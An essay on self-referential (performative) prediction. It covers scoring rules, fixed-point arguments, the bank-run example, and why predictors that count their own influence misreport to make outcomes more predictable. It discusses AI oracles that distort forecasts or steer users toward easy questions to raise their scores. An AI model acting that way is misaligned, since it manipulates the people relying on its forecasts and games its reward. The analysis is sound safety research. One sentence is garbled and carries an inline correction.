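# Predictors that condition on their own outputs: self-referential prediction and decision theory

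## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A self-referential prediction is a forecast whose publication affects the event it describes. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. A forecast of heavy traffic can prevent it by leading drivers to take other roads. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can predict correctly under such conditions. Machine learning researchers, who call these forecasts performative, have returned to the problem because engineers train predictors by rewarding correct answers. A predictor whose answers affect events can be correct either by describing the world well or by changing events to match its answer.

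The standard example is the bank run, which Robert Merton used in 1948 when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her savings. Her withdrawal makes the next depositor more likely to believe the same, he withdraws too, and together the withdrawals ruin the bank. Biggs adds a condition that Merton left implicit, that the people involved mistake the order of causes. They take the failure as proof that the bank was unsound all along. Merton called the opposite case, where a belief leads to behaviour that makes it untrue, a "suicidal prophecy".

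Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, adapt Merton's parable so that a newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use p to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run depends on p. The reaction function f maps the announced probability p to the probability f(p) that the event then has. If nobody reads the newspaper, f is flat, and the chance of a run stays at, say, 10 per cent whatever the AI announces. If the announcement frightens readers into withdrawing, f rises with p. In the traffic example, f falls as p rises. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to two kinds of people, "trackers", who do what they expect others to do (depositors in a run), and "hermits", who do the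 opposite (drivers avoiding a jam).

### Scoring rules

Building a machine to be correct requires a measure of correctness. For probabilities, the usual choice is a scoring rule, a function S(p, y) that assigns a number to an announced probability p once the outcome y is known (y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). A human forecaster might receive this number as a payment, and a training procedure adjusts a machine to increase it.

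Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70 per cent, and 0.70 if she reports 100 per cent. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one.

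The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is S(p, y) = −(y − p)². If the true probability is 0.7, announcing 0.7 has an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21, while announcing either 0.9 or 0.5 gives −0.25. The shortfall is always the square of the distance between the announcement and the true probability. The logarithmic rule is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the true probability is again 0.7, announcing 0.7 has an expected score of −0.611, while 0.9 gives −0.765 and 0.5 gives −0.693. Both rules are strictly proper, but the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability placed on the actual outcome approaches zero.

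The logarithmic rule with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss, which, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, developers use to train large language models. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that followed. Training a language model this way therefore amounts to a long series of forecasts under a strictly proper rule.

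The calculations above held the true probability at 0.7 while the announcement varied. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules likewise assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. When f is not flat, the assumption fails. The event then has probability f(p), which depends on the report p, so "report the true probability" is no longer a complete instruction.

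### Self-consistent answers

One natural fix is to require a prediction that stays correct after it is announced. If f(p) is the probability of an event after a prediction of p is announced, a self-consistent prediction is one for which f(p) = p, also called a fixed point of f. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt this as their standard of honesty because readers can plan around such a prediction but can't rely on one where p and f(p) are far apart. A situation may have several self-consistent predictions. In their bank-run example, 10, 60 and 90 per cent all qualify, and the bank's prospects differ considerably between them.

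Sometimes no prediction can be correct once it is revealed. If the predictor must say yes or no, a contrary reader can always make it wrong by doing the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that receives a prediction of whether it will flash its red or green light, then flashes the other one. A program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the opposite digit does the same thing. Philosophers have discussed the puzzle since Karl Popper and Michael Scriven raised versions of it, Scriven in 1965, because it seems to limit prediction even in a fully deterministic world. More data and faster computation do not help, because the predictor has to reveal its answer before the box acts, and that answer is one of the causes of what the box does.

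A predictor has more options if it can announce a probability instead of a single outcome. *Fixed points and free will*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models this by letting the reader act at random. The reader sees the announced probabilities, then chooses its own and draws its action from them. Suppose the contrary box flashes green with probability 1 − p when the predictor announces probability p for green. An announcement of 50 per cent is then exactly right, while 90 per cent and 10 per cent are both badly wrong.

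Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast over any finite number of outcomes whenever f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The proof is short for a single probability p. Since f(p) is also a probability, f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Because this difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

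If f also damps changes, so that shifting the announcement always shifts the event's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that amount, there is exactly one self-consistent answer. If there were two, 0.2 apart, f would have to keep the difference at 0.2 instead of shrinking it. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent answer is 0.4. A forecaster can approach it by repeatedly announcing the probability that her last announcement produced. Announcing 0.8 gives the event a probability of 0.6, announcing 0.6 gives 0.5, announcing 0.5 gives 0.45, and so on toward 0.4. The bank-run curve has a slope greater than 1 in places, which allows it to have three self-consistent answers.

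This argument assumes that the probability of the event varies continuously with the announced probability. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which this assumption fails. Policymakers impose social distancing if the announced probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing prevents the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing and the outbreak occurs. Every announcement above one half is therefore wrong because the outbreak has probability 0, and every announcement at or below one half is wrong because it has probability 1. A contrary box with a similar threshold would make every probability forecast wrong, just as the simple box makes every yes-or-no prediction wrong. A probability forecast can therefore be correct despite a contrary reader only if the reader's response varies gradually with the announced number. That is a fair assumption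 for a large crowd of depositors who panic at different probabilities, but a poor one for a single official with a fixed threshold.

The discussion of *Fixed points and free will* includes a more technical version of the worry. Programs read strings of digits, and some continuous functions on the space of digit strings have no fixed point, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. One example is a program that flips the first binary digit of whatever it reads. The escape therefore also depends on the reader responding to the size of the number rather than to how it is written.

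### The dispute over social prediction

This use of Brouwer's theorem came from a dispute in economics. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can negate itself. Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered a commodity market in which suppliers base their expectations partly on a public price forecast P. The resulting price is R(P), where R is a reaction function with a price in place of a probability. They used Brouwer's theorem to show that if R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P* satisfies R(P*) = P*. Herbert Simon applied the same theorem to elections, where a published poll may shift votes. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties of social prediction are already present in private prediction, where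 the forecast is not published. If a forecaster can work out what would happen without an announcement, an accurate public forecast is also possible in principle.

Critics first attacked the mathematics of Simon's proof. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) called his use of Brouwer's theorem misplaced and argued that what he really had to establish lay outside mathematics. John Barrow, in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that the theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. His objection applies to exact predictions of a head count, but much less to announced probabilities, which can vary smoothly even when the choice itself is between two candidates.

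The economic objections seem to me-free of that reply.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "That reply does not meet the economic objections."]

Palacio-Vera points out that to find P*, a forecaster must know R in full, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast, because R changes with their degree of belief. A correct public forecast may therefore exist even if no forecaster can find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct forecast may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

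*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) solves both the problem of finding the forecast and the problem of jumps, but with a weaker notion of correctness. The forecaster does not know the reaction function f. It publishes forecasts, observes what follows, and learns a rule that may choose its announcements at random. The rule's errors average out to nearly zero on every test in a collection fixed beforehand, even if f has jumps. This average can hide large errors in individual forecasts. In the pandemic example, a forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 49 and 51 per cent will see outbreaks half the time. That matches her average announcement of 50 per cent, but each announcement is far from the probability of an outbreak once it is published.

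### A measured case

The theory of how forecasts move events is much clearer than the size of the effect in practice. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, describes how a candidate's apparent inevitability might depress turnout among that candidate's own supporters. It leaves the size of such effects as an open empirical question, since donors and journalists respond to polls and debates at the same time. The underlying difficulty, which Biggs identifies, is that banks also fail because they really are insolvent, so a forecast that came true is weak evidence that the forecast caused the outcome. To isolate the effect of a forecast, an experimenter has to change what people believe while holding everything else constant.

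In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave 1,305 participants a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory. Box A held one dollar, and Box B held three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The experimenters told them that Box B held the three dollars only if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone. Their choice could no longer change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants who were told about the AI took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 who were told that a random wheel had determined its contents. In a second study of 601 people, the shares were 42 to 45 per cent with the AI and 15.3 per cent without it.

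No algorithm predicted anything in these studies, and participants did not see the supposed prediction before they chose. The figures therefore measure the effect of believing that a prediction exists, rather than f. A fourth study comes closer to measuring f. Over five rounds, 201 participants learned after each choice what the AI had "predicted", which was always the same for a given participant. The predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, the rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they earned nothing when they took it alone, and they may simply have learned to take both. Behaviour moved towards the prediction under either explanation, but the second does not require participants to have believed the prediction.

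### Oracles and tools

The problem affects two proposals for safe AI. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an oracle AI as one that makes predictions about the world but does not autonomously pursue goals. Holden Karnofsky brought the term "tool AI" into a 2012 exchange on AI risk to describe a system that works out an answer or a plan and displays it, so that a person can decide what to do. Both proposals leave action to people, but people consult an oracle in order to act on its predictions, and once they do, f is no longer flat. A bank's depositors would have more reason to heed an excellent forecaster than a poor one, so the influence may well grow as the predictions improve.

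A score computed after the event is the same whether the prediction described the outcome or helped to cause it. This raises the question of whether a machine built to predict correctly also learns to make its predictions come true.

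## Two ways to maximise correctness

The answer depends on what it means to maximise the expected score, which has two meanings unless f is flat. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing probability p when the event's actual probability is q. It equals q times the score the forecaster gets if the event happens, plus (1 − q) times the score she gets if it does not. A predictor can choose p to maximise S(p, q) while letting q change with p, or while holding q fixed.

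An *output-conditioned predictor* lets q move. For each probability it could announce, it works out the chance the event would have after that announcement, which is f(p), and it announces the probability with the highest expected score:

p = argmax S(p, f(p))

Argmax stands for the value of p at which the expression after it is largest. An *outcome-fixed predictor* takes some probability q for the event as given and chooses

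p = argmax S(p, q), with q constant

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this second search always ends at p = q. An outcome-fixed predictor therefore reports the probability it started with, so its report depends entirely on where q came from.

If a run has a 10 per cent chance whatever the newspaper prints, both predictors announce 10 per cent. We can't distinguish them by testing them on past events either. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a predictor trained on historical data has seen no cases in which its own answer affected the outcome, so its record doesn't show how it will behave in such cases.

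The quadratic rule makes it easy to see where the two objectives part. The expected squared error of a forecast is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the error of the announcement. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which is 0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. An outcome-fixed predictor can reduce only the first term, because its announcement doesn't change q. An output-conditioned predictor can reduce both, because q is now f(p) and a different announcement may produce a more predictable event. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post that Treutlein and Hudson worked on, also explained that a predictor can improve its score both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

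### The bank run, calculated

Oesterheld and colleagues give the bank-run curve as a formula:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at the three self-consistent answers, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper announces a probability between 10 and 60 per cent, a run is less likely than announced, and if it announces one between 60 and 90 per cent, a run is more likely. Above 90 per cent a run is less likely than announced, because some depositors would not withdraw their money even if the newspaper said a run was certain.

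The scores below come from putting this formula into the two scoring rules, not from the paper. The quadratic column uses the scale that Oesterheld and colleagues prefer, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 − 2(y − p)². On this scale, a perfect forecast scores 1 and a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.5. The change of scale doesn't affect which announcement scores best.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
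|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | minus infinity |

Under the quadratic rule, the output-conditioned predictor gives a run a probability of 100 per cent. The actual chance of a run given that prediction is 94.6 per cent, so the prediction is wrong by more than five percentage points, yet it scores higher than any of the three answers that would have been exactly right. The inaccuracy adds 0.003 to the expected squared error, but the prediction reduces the part due to the event's unpredictability to 0.051, from 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent.

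Suppose the predictor notices that the true chance of a run is 94.6 per cent and corrects its announcement to match. Slightly fewer depositors panic, so the chance of a run drops to 92.6 per cent and the expected score falls from 0.892 to 0.862. If q had stayed at 0.946, the same correction would have raised the score slightly, from 0.892 to 0.898. Under the same scoring rule and with the same depositors, a predictor that treats q as fixed would therefore make the correction, while one that accounts for its effect on q would not.

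The logarithmic rule deters a forecast of certainty here because its penalty is unlimited. The best announcement is about 97 per cent, and the true chance is then about 94 per cent. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* counts this avoidance of 0 and 1 as a safety advantage of the logarithmic rule. The advantage is modest, because the announcement is still about three and a half points too high and the bank still almost certainly fails.

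In the top row of the table, the best reassuring announcement under the quadratic rule is about 3 per cent, which understates a true chance of about 8. So the predictor exaggerates whether it reassures or alarms. The alarming forecast scores 0.048 points better in this example only because depositors who read the most alarming forecast behave a little more predictably than those who read the most soothing one. The score does not depend on whether the bank survives.

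A slight change to the scoring rule can reverse such a small margin. Suppose the newspaper deducts a tenth of a point from the predictor's quadratic score whenever a run occurs. The rule remains strictly proper, because for a fixed q the expected deduction is the same whatever the predictor announces, so an outcome-fixed predictor behaves as before. An output-conditioned predictor now does best by announcing about 3 per cent, for an expected score of 0.836, against 0.797 for announcing a certain run. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* constructs strictly proper rules that favour either outcome, which amount to the quadratic rule with a bonus for that outcome.

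One possible remedy is to reward the predictor for good outcomes. Hudson and Treutlein object that choosing the answer that is better for people raises the same problem as getting an AI agent to act on people's behalf, which building a mere predictor was supposed to avoid. The objection seems right to me in general, but less pressing for a single bank, where everyone agrees which outcome is good.

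Maximising expected score also distorts forecasts that make the predicted event less likely, though often by less. If the chance of a traffic jam is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p when the forecast is p, a higher forecast makes a jam less likely, and the only self-consistent forecast is 40 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, an output-conditioned predictor announces 42.5 per cent, which results in a 38.75 per cent chance of a jam. It overstates the risk slightly because making a jam less likely makes the outcome more predictable. This raises its expected score by only 0.0025 compared with announcing 40 per cent.

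### What the outcome-fixed predictor takes as given

The outcome-fixed predictor has no incentive to exaggerate, but its definition is incomplete. It announces q, and in the bank run q depends on what the newspaper prints, which the predictor has not yet decided. It therefore needs some expectation about its own announcement before it can hold the outcome fixed.

The predictor might forecast what would happen if the newspaper printed nothing. Suppose the chance of a run would then be 30 per cent. (This number does not come from the curve f, because even printing "no chance of a run" is an announcement, and leads to a run 8.1 per cent of the time.) The predictor announces 30 per cent, which would have been correct if the newspaper had printed nothing, but the newspaper prints the forecast and the chance of a run becomes 24.6 per cent.

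If the predictor expects to announce 50 per cent, then q = f(0.5) = 0.476. It announces 47.6 per cent, and the true chance of a run is then 44.6 per cent. If it is instead unsure what it will say, and considers every announcement from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, q is the average height of the curve, about 0.489. After it announces that figure, the chance of a run is about 46 per cent. The predictor isn't trying to sway depositors in either case, but both figures are wrong once published.

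A predictor avoids this error only if it correctly expects what it will announce. It must expect to say p, conclude that the event has probability f(p), and then say p, which requires f(p) = p. In the bank run, 10, 60 and 90 per cent all meet this condition. The objective does not determine which one the predictor announces, because each is the best announcement for a predictor that expects to make it. This is true even of 60 per cent, which has the lowest score of the three. If q stays at 0.6, announcing 60 per cent scores 0.52 and switching to 90 per cent scores only 0.34. An output-conditioned predictor would switch, because it expects the depositors to respond to the new announcement.

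Hudson and Treutlein describe a similar range of possibilities. A predictor that does not recognise itself in the world it models may model a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on, until the chain settles on a self-consistent answer. Or it may use a rough guess about its own output, or the output of a simpler predictor, in place of the copy. That ends the regress and gives a single answer, but someone has to choose the guess or the simpler predictor. They say such a predictor could be described as forecasting a different world, but they prefer to say that it forecasts ours imperfectly. The bank-run figures fit either description, because 47.6 per cent is exact for a world in which the newspaper prints 50 and three points off for the world in which it prints 47.6.

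### Names for the two objectives

Machine learning researchers already had a pair of terms for this contrast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for any model whose use changes the data it meets, such as a credit score that affects who can repay a loan. Oesterheld and colleagues translate them into the language of forecasts. A report is *performatively optimal* if it maximises S(p, f(p)), so an output-conditioned predictor always gives a performatively optimal report. A report p* is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the outcome that it produces:

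p* = argmax S(p, f(p*))

The star matters. The search varies p, while f(p*) stays at the value that announcing p* would bring about.

Under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable reports are exactly the self-consistent ones. If f(p*) = p*, then the event has probability p* once p* is public, and a proper rule makes p* a best report for that probability. Conversely, if p* is stable, it is a best report for an event of probability f(p*). A strictly proper rule makes f(p*) the only best report for that event, so p* = f(p*). The converse requires strictness because a rule that gave every forecast the same score would make every report stable, including those that are not self-consistent.

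Performative stability therefore requires a predictor to hold the outcome fixed and also to have a correct expectation about itself. The 47.6 per cent forecast meets only the first condition, so it is not performatively stable.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, recast the difference as a game between two players, who might be two parts of one predictor. A forecaster chooses p and receives the score S(p, q). A world-modeller chooses q and scores higher the closer q is to f(p). If they move at the same time, the equilibria, where neither player can improve alone, are the self-consistent predictions p = q = f(p). Announcing that a run is certain is not an equilibrium, because the world-modeller would answer with 94.6 per cent and the forecaster, treating that number as fixed, would want to change her announcement to match. If the players and payoffs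 stay the same but the forecaster moves first, she can foresee the world-modeller's response, so she picks the performatively optimal report.

The distinction extends beyond probabilities. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) calls a model stable if retraining it on the data it generated would return the same model, and optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own use generates. In one of his examples, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with longer predicted times more prominently. Suppose a video's quality is worth 5 minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds half a minute. The stable prediction is 10 minutes, since 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If each predicted minute added a full minute, no prediction would be stable, because visitors would always watch for 5 minutes longer than predicted.

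The two objectives can agree even when the prediction influences the outcome. In the video example, they agree under squared error if actual viewing times scatter around their average by the same amount whatever the platform predicts. The prediction then affects how long people watch but not how predictable their viewing times are, so 10 minutes is both the stable and the optimal prediction. The objectives seldom agree for a yes-or-no event, because its unpredictability, q(1 − q), depends on its probability q and falls as q approaches 0 or 1.

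Writers on AI safety also use two terms introduced by Hudson and Treutlein. A *consequence-aware* predictor takes the effects of its prediction into account when choosing it, and a *consequence-blind* predictor does not. An output-conditioned predictor is consequence-aware and an outcome-fixed predictor is consequence-blind, but consequence-awareness is the broader category. An output-conditioned predictor, as defined here, considers only how its report affects the event being predicted, while a consequence-aware predictor might also take into account its score on later questions. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a predictor that maximises total accuracy over its lifetime, and so steers its users toward asking a rapid stream of easy questions. Such a predictor could accept a lower score on the bank run question to get those easy questions, so the formula S(p, f(p)) does not describe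 it.

They also write that a consequence-blind predictor has only one valid prediction, since it treats the rest of the world as constant. This holds once q has a value but, as their own discussion of copies and simpler predictors implies, it doesn't determine whether q is 10, 30, 47.6 or 90 per cent in the bank run.

### Honesty, self-consistency and influence

Honesty, self-consistency and freedom from influence are different properties, though discussions of these predictors often treat them as near synonyms. Doing so causes little harm when f is flat and the forecaster is well informed, but in the bank run a prediction can have one of these properties without having all three.

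A report is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes. Oesterheld and colleagues note that applying this to a machine assumes one can ascribe explicit beliefs to it. But a forecaster's belief about a run changes when she learns what the newspaper will print. The predictor that expects to announce 50 per cent believes, while choosing its report, that a run has a 47.6 per cent chance, and it reports that figure, so it is honest in the everyday sense. Once it takes its actual announcement into account, it should believe 44.6 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues measure honesty against this later belief, so only self-consistent reports meet their standard.

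That standard is awkward when no self-consistent answer exists. In the pandemic example, it would make every possible forecast dishonest, even one with a footnote explaining the problem. It seems better to say that the forecaster cannot be self-consistent, and to keep "dishonest" for the predictor that says a run is certain while calculating its chance at 94.6 per cent. Even a forecaster who is honest by the stricter standard may be wrong, because her belief depends on her own estimate of f. If she misjudges how easily depositors take fright, her report can match her belief and still differ from the true chance.

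A self-consistent report can have any amount of influence on the outcome, including none. A newspaper that prints 90 per cent and one that prints 10 per cent are both exactly right, but the first will probably have ruined the bank. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* objected to its use of "self-fulfilling prophecy" for every fixed point, because a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point, yet nobody thinks the forecast makes the sun rise. The reply accepted that the term should perhaps require at least two fixed points. The bank run meets that requirement, but a forecast can also have a strong influence when there is only one fixed point. With the earlier curve f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, for instance, a forecaster can move the chance of the event to anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

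It also matters whether a predictor chooses its report for the sake of its influence or merely has influence. An outcome-fixed predictor that announces 90 per cent frightens the same depositors as any other source of that number, but their reaction gives it no reason to prefer 90 to 10. Hudson and Treutlein illustrate this with an event that has two self-consistent forecasts, one giving outcome A an 80 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent. A predictor that maximises its expected score chooses 80 because the outcome is then easier to predict, with an expected score of 0.68 rather than 0.58 on the quadratic scale used above. A predictor that only reports its estimates has no preference between the two, so something else has to determine which forecast it reports.

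Treutlein and Hudson consider the outcome-fixed predictor safer, because its reports are accurate and it does not select among them for a purpose of its own. They add that the self-consistent answer it reaches depends on the starting point and details of its search, and that the search itself may lead to bad outcomes. A predictor that settles on 90 per cent without aiming for it is as dangerous to the bank as one that does so on purpose. The choice of predictor matters when someone can ensure that the only self-consistent answer is harmless. The outcome-fixed predictor will then report that answer if its expectation about itself is correct, while the output-conditioned predictor may still depart from it for a better score.

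## What a predictor reports when it counts its own influence

An output-conditioned predictor can depart from the self-consistent answer even when there is only one and its influence is weak. Suppose an event's only self-consistent forecast is 60 per cent, and each point added to the announcement adds a quarter of a point to the event's probability. The reaction function is a straight line with a slope of 0.25:

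f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6)

Under the quadratic rule, the predictor announces 65 per cent, and the event then has a 61.25 per cent chance.

To see why, start at 60 per cent and raise the announcement by one point. The event's probability rises to 60.25 per cent, so the forecast is now wrong by three quarters of a point. That adds about 0.00006 to the expected squared error. But the event has also become slightly more predictable, which subtracts about 0.00051, nine times as much. A small misreport costs very little because the rule squares the error, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the size of the misreport. If the predictor announces d above 0.6, its expected squared error changes by

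−0.05d + 0.5d²

which is lowest at d = 0.05. The saving there is only 0.00125 out of a total of 0.24. A predictor that announced 70 per cent would score exactly as well as one that announced 60.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved this case for any slope. If the self-consistent answer is p* and the slope is α, the best report under the quadratic rule is

p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4α)

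as long as α is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. The table keeps the self-consistent answer at 60 per cent and varies the slope.

| Slope of f | Best report | True chance after the report | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 61.25% | 60.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 8 |

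When the slope α is above one half, the best report is always 0 or 1. Misreporting by d moves the event's probability by αd, which leaves an error of (1 − α)d and a squared error of (1 − α)²d². The event's unpredictability also falls at an accelerating rate as its probability approaches 0 or 1, which contributes a reduction of α²d². If α is below one half, the squared error grows faster than the reduction, and the predictor stops where they balance. If α is above one half, the reduction grows faster, so a predictor that gains by moving a little gains more by moving further, until its report reaches 0 or 1. In the table, the report reaches 100 per cent at a lower slope, about 0.44.

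The error shrinks again at high slopes because the event's probability moves most of the way to the forecast. This is a poor sort of accuracy. At a slope of 0.8, the forecast is off by only eight points, but the predictor has raised the chance of the event from 60 to 92 per cent.

Chan also considered a reaction in which an extreme forecast pulls the event back towards even odds, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. The expert then understates the probability of the more likely outcome, because a confident forecast would make the result harder to predict. The direction of the error therefore depends on how people react, and someone who doesn't know how they react can't simply correct for it.

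An audit reduces the distortion. In the example with a slope of 0.25, an expected fine of half the squared misreport lowers the announcement from 65 to 62.5 per cent. Chan proved that no finite fine lowers it to 60, because the fine for a small misreport is almost zero. Combining audits with a flat salary would lower it to 60, because the fine would then be the expert's only incentive. But the auditor needs to know how far the report was from the truth, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a fine on an algorithm.

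### Why the self-consistent answer is rarely best

These examples used particular scoring rules and reactions. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether another strictly proper rule would avoid the problem. Their answer uses a curve, G(p), the expected score for announcing p when the event's true probability is p. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches its minimum of −0.25 at p = 0.5.

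Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score for honest reports, plotted against the true probability, is a strictly convex curve, meaning that it bends upward throughout. The expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. This line lies below the curve everywhere else, and the gap at q is the expected score the forecaster loses by announcing p instead of q.

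Oesterheld and colleagues use this picture to prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes favors a report that is not self-consistent. For any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a world in which p* is the only self-consistent answer, yet another report scores higher. They start with a world where every announcement comes exactly true, so that f(p) = p. All forecasts are then honest, but because G is strictly convex, at least one of them, p′, scores higher than p*. They then tilt f very slightly so that it crosses the line f(p) = p only at p*. The forecast p′ is no longer exactly right, but its expected score has barely changed, so it still beats p*.

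For example, let the self-consistent forecast p* be 60 per cent and give f a slope of 0.95, so that the event's chance moves almost as much as the forecast does. Announcing 90 per cent then produces an 88.5 per cent chance. The expected squared error under the quadratic rule is 0.102, compared with 0.24 for announcing 60 per cent. This example leaves open whether the failure requires such an unusually steep slope.

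It does not, because of how the predictor's expected score changes as it raises its report:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, g(p) is the slope of G, and g′(p) measures how sharply G bends. The first term is the gain from moving the report closer to the truth, and the second is the gain from changing the event's probability. In the second term, g(p) equals the forecaster's score if the event happens minus her score if it doesn't. A forecaster who announces 65 per cent under the quadratic rule loses 0.1225 if the event happens and 0.4225 if it doesn't, so she is 0.3 better off if it happens, as if she had bet on it.

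At a self-consistent answer the first term is zero. If the answer is also the best report, and lies strictly between 0 and 1, the second term must be zero too. So either f is flat at that point, or the forecaster would get the same score whatever the outcome, which under the quadratic rule happens only at 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth f drawn at random from a distribution that gives no special weight to any particular value or slope, the probability that either condition holds at a self-consistent answer is zero.

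The theorem is restricted to reports strictly between 0 and 1 because a predictor already at 0 or 1 can't make its report more extreme. If predicting a bank run with 100 per cent probability made the run certain, 100 per cent would be both self-consistent and the best report. The theorem also doesn't show how large the error is. A forecast that barely affects its outcome will almost surely be wrong, but perhaps by only a millionth of a point.

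### How large the error can be

The same expression gives the size. At the best report between 0 and 1 the two terms cancel, so the gap between report and truth is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

The error is the predictor's influence times the steepness of G, divided by G's curvature. It therefore grows with the predictor's influence and its stake in the outcome, and shrinks as the penalty for misreporting gets sharper. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into an upper bound that also covers reports of 0 and 1, and extend it to any finite number of outcomes.

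Under the quadratic rule, steepness divided by curvature is the distance of the report from one half. At a slope of 0.25 and a report of 65 per cent, the error is 0.25 × 0.15, or 3.75 points, as before. The distance from one half can't exceed 0.5, so a predictor with a slope of 0.25 is wrong by at most 12.5 points. The error is that large if the self-consistent answer is 83.3 per cent, because the predictor then announces 100 per cent and the event has an 87.5 per cent chance.

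The logarithmic rule has a tighter limit, about 0.22 times the slope, because G bends very sharply near 0 and 1. In the same world, a predictor trained on it reports about 90 per cent when the true chance is 85 per cent. The two rules differ much less in the middle of the scale, where the first example's report of 65 per cent becomes 64.6 per cent under the logarithmic rule.

Percentage points can understate the error for rare events, though. Suppose the self-consistent probability of some disaster is 1 per cent and the slope is again 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 0.35 per cent, and the chance of the disaster is then about 0.84 per cent. The forecast is too low by only about half a percentage point, but anyone who relies on it when buying insurance will think the risk is less than half its actual size. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise found that errors near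 0 and 1 remain large under this rule when measured in log odds, which reflect such ratios.

A second bound limits how far the report can be from the self-consistent answer. If the slope of f never exceeds L, and L is less than 1, this distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the first example, 3.75 points divided by 0.75 gives 5 points, the distance from 60 to 65. For a given error, the bound grows without limit as L approaches 1.

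Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a reaction function that rises at a slope of 0.97 until the announcement reaches 80 per cent, and is flat after that. The only self-consistent report is 80 per cent, but the best report under the quadratic rule is 0, which leaves the event with a 2.4 per cent chance. An observer who checked this forecast against events would find it quite accurate and have no reason to suspect that a different forecast could have made the event likely.

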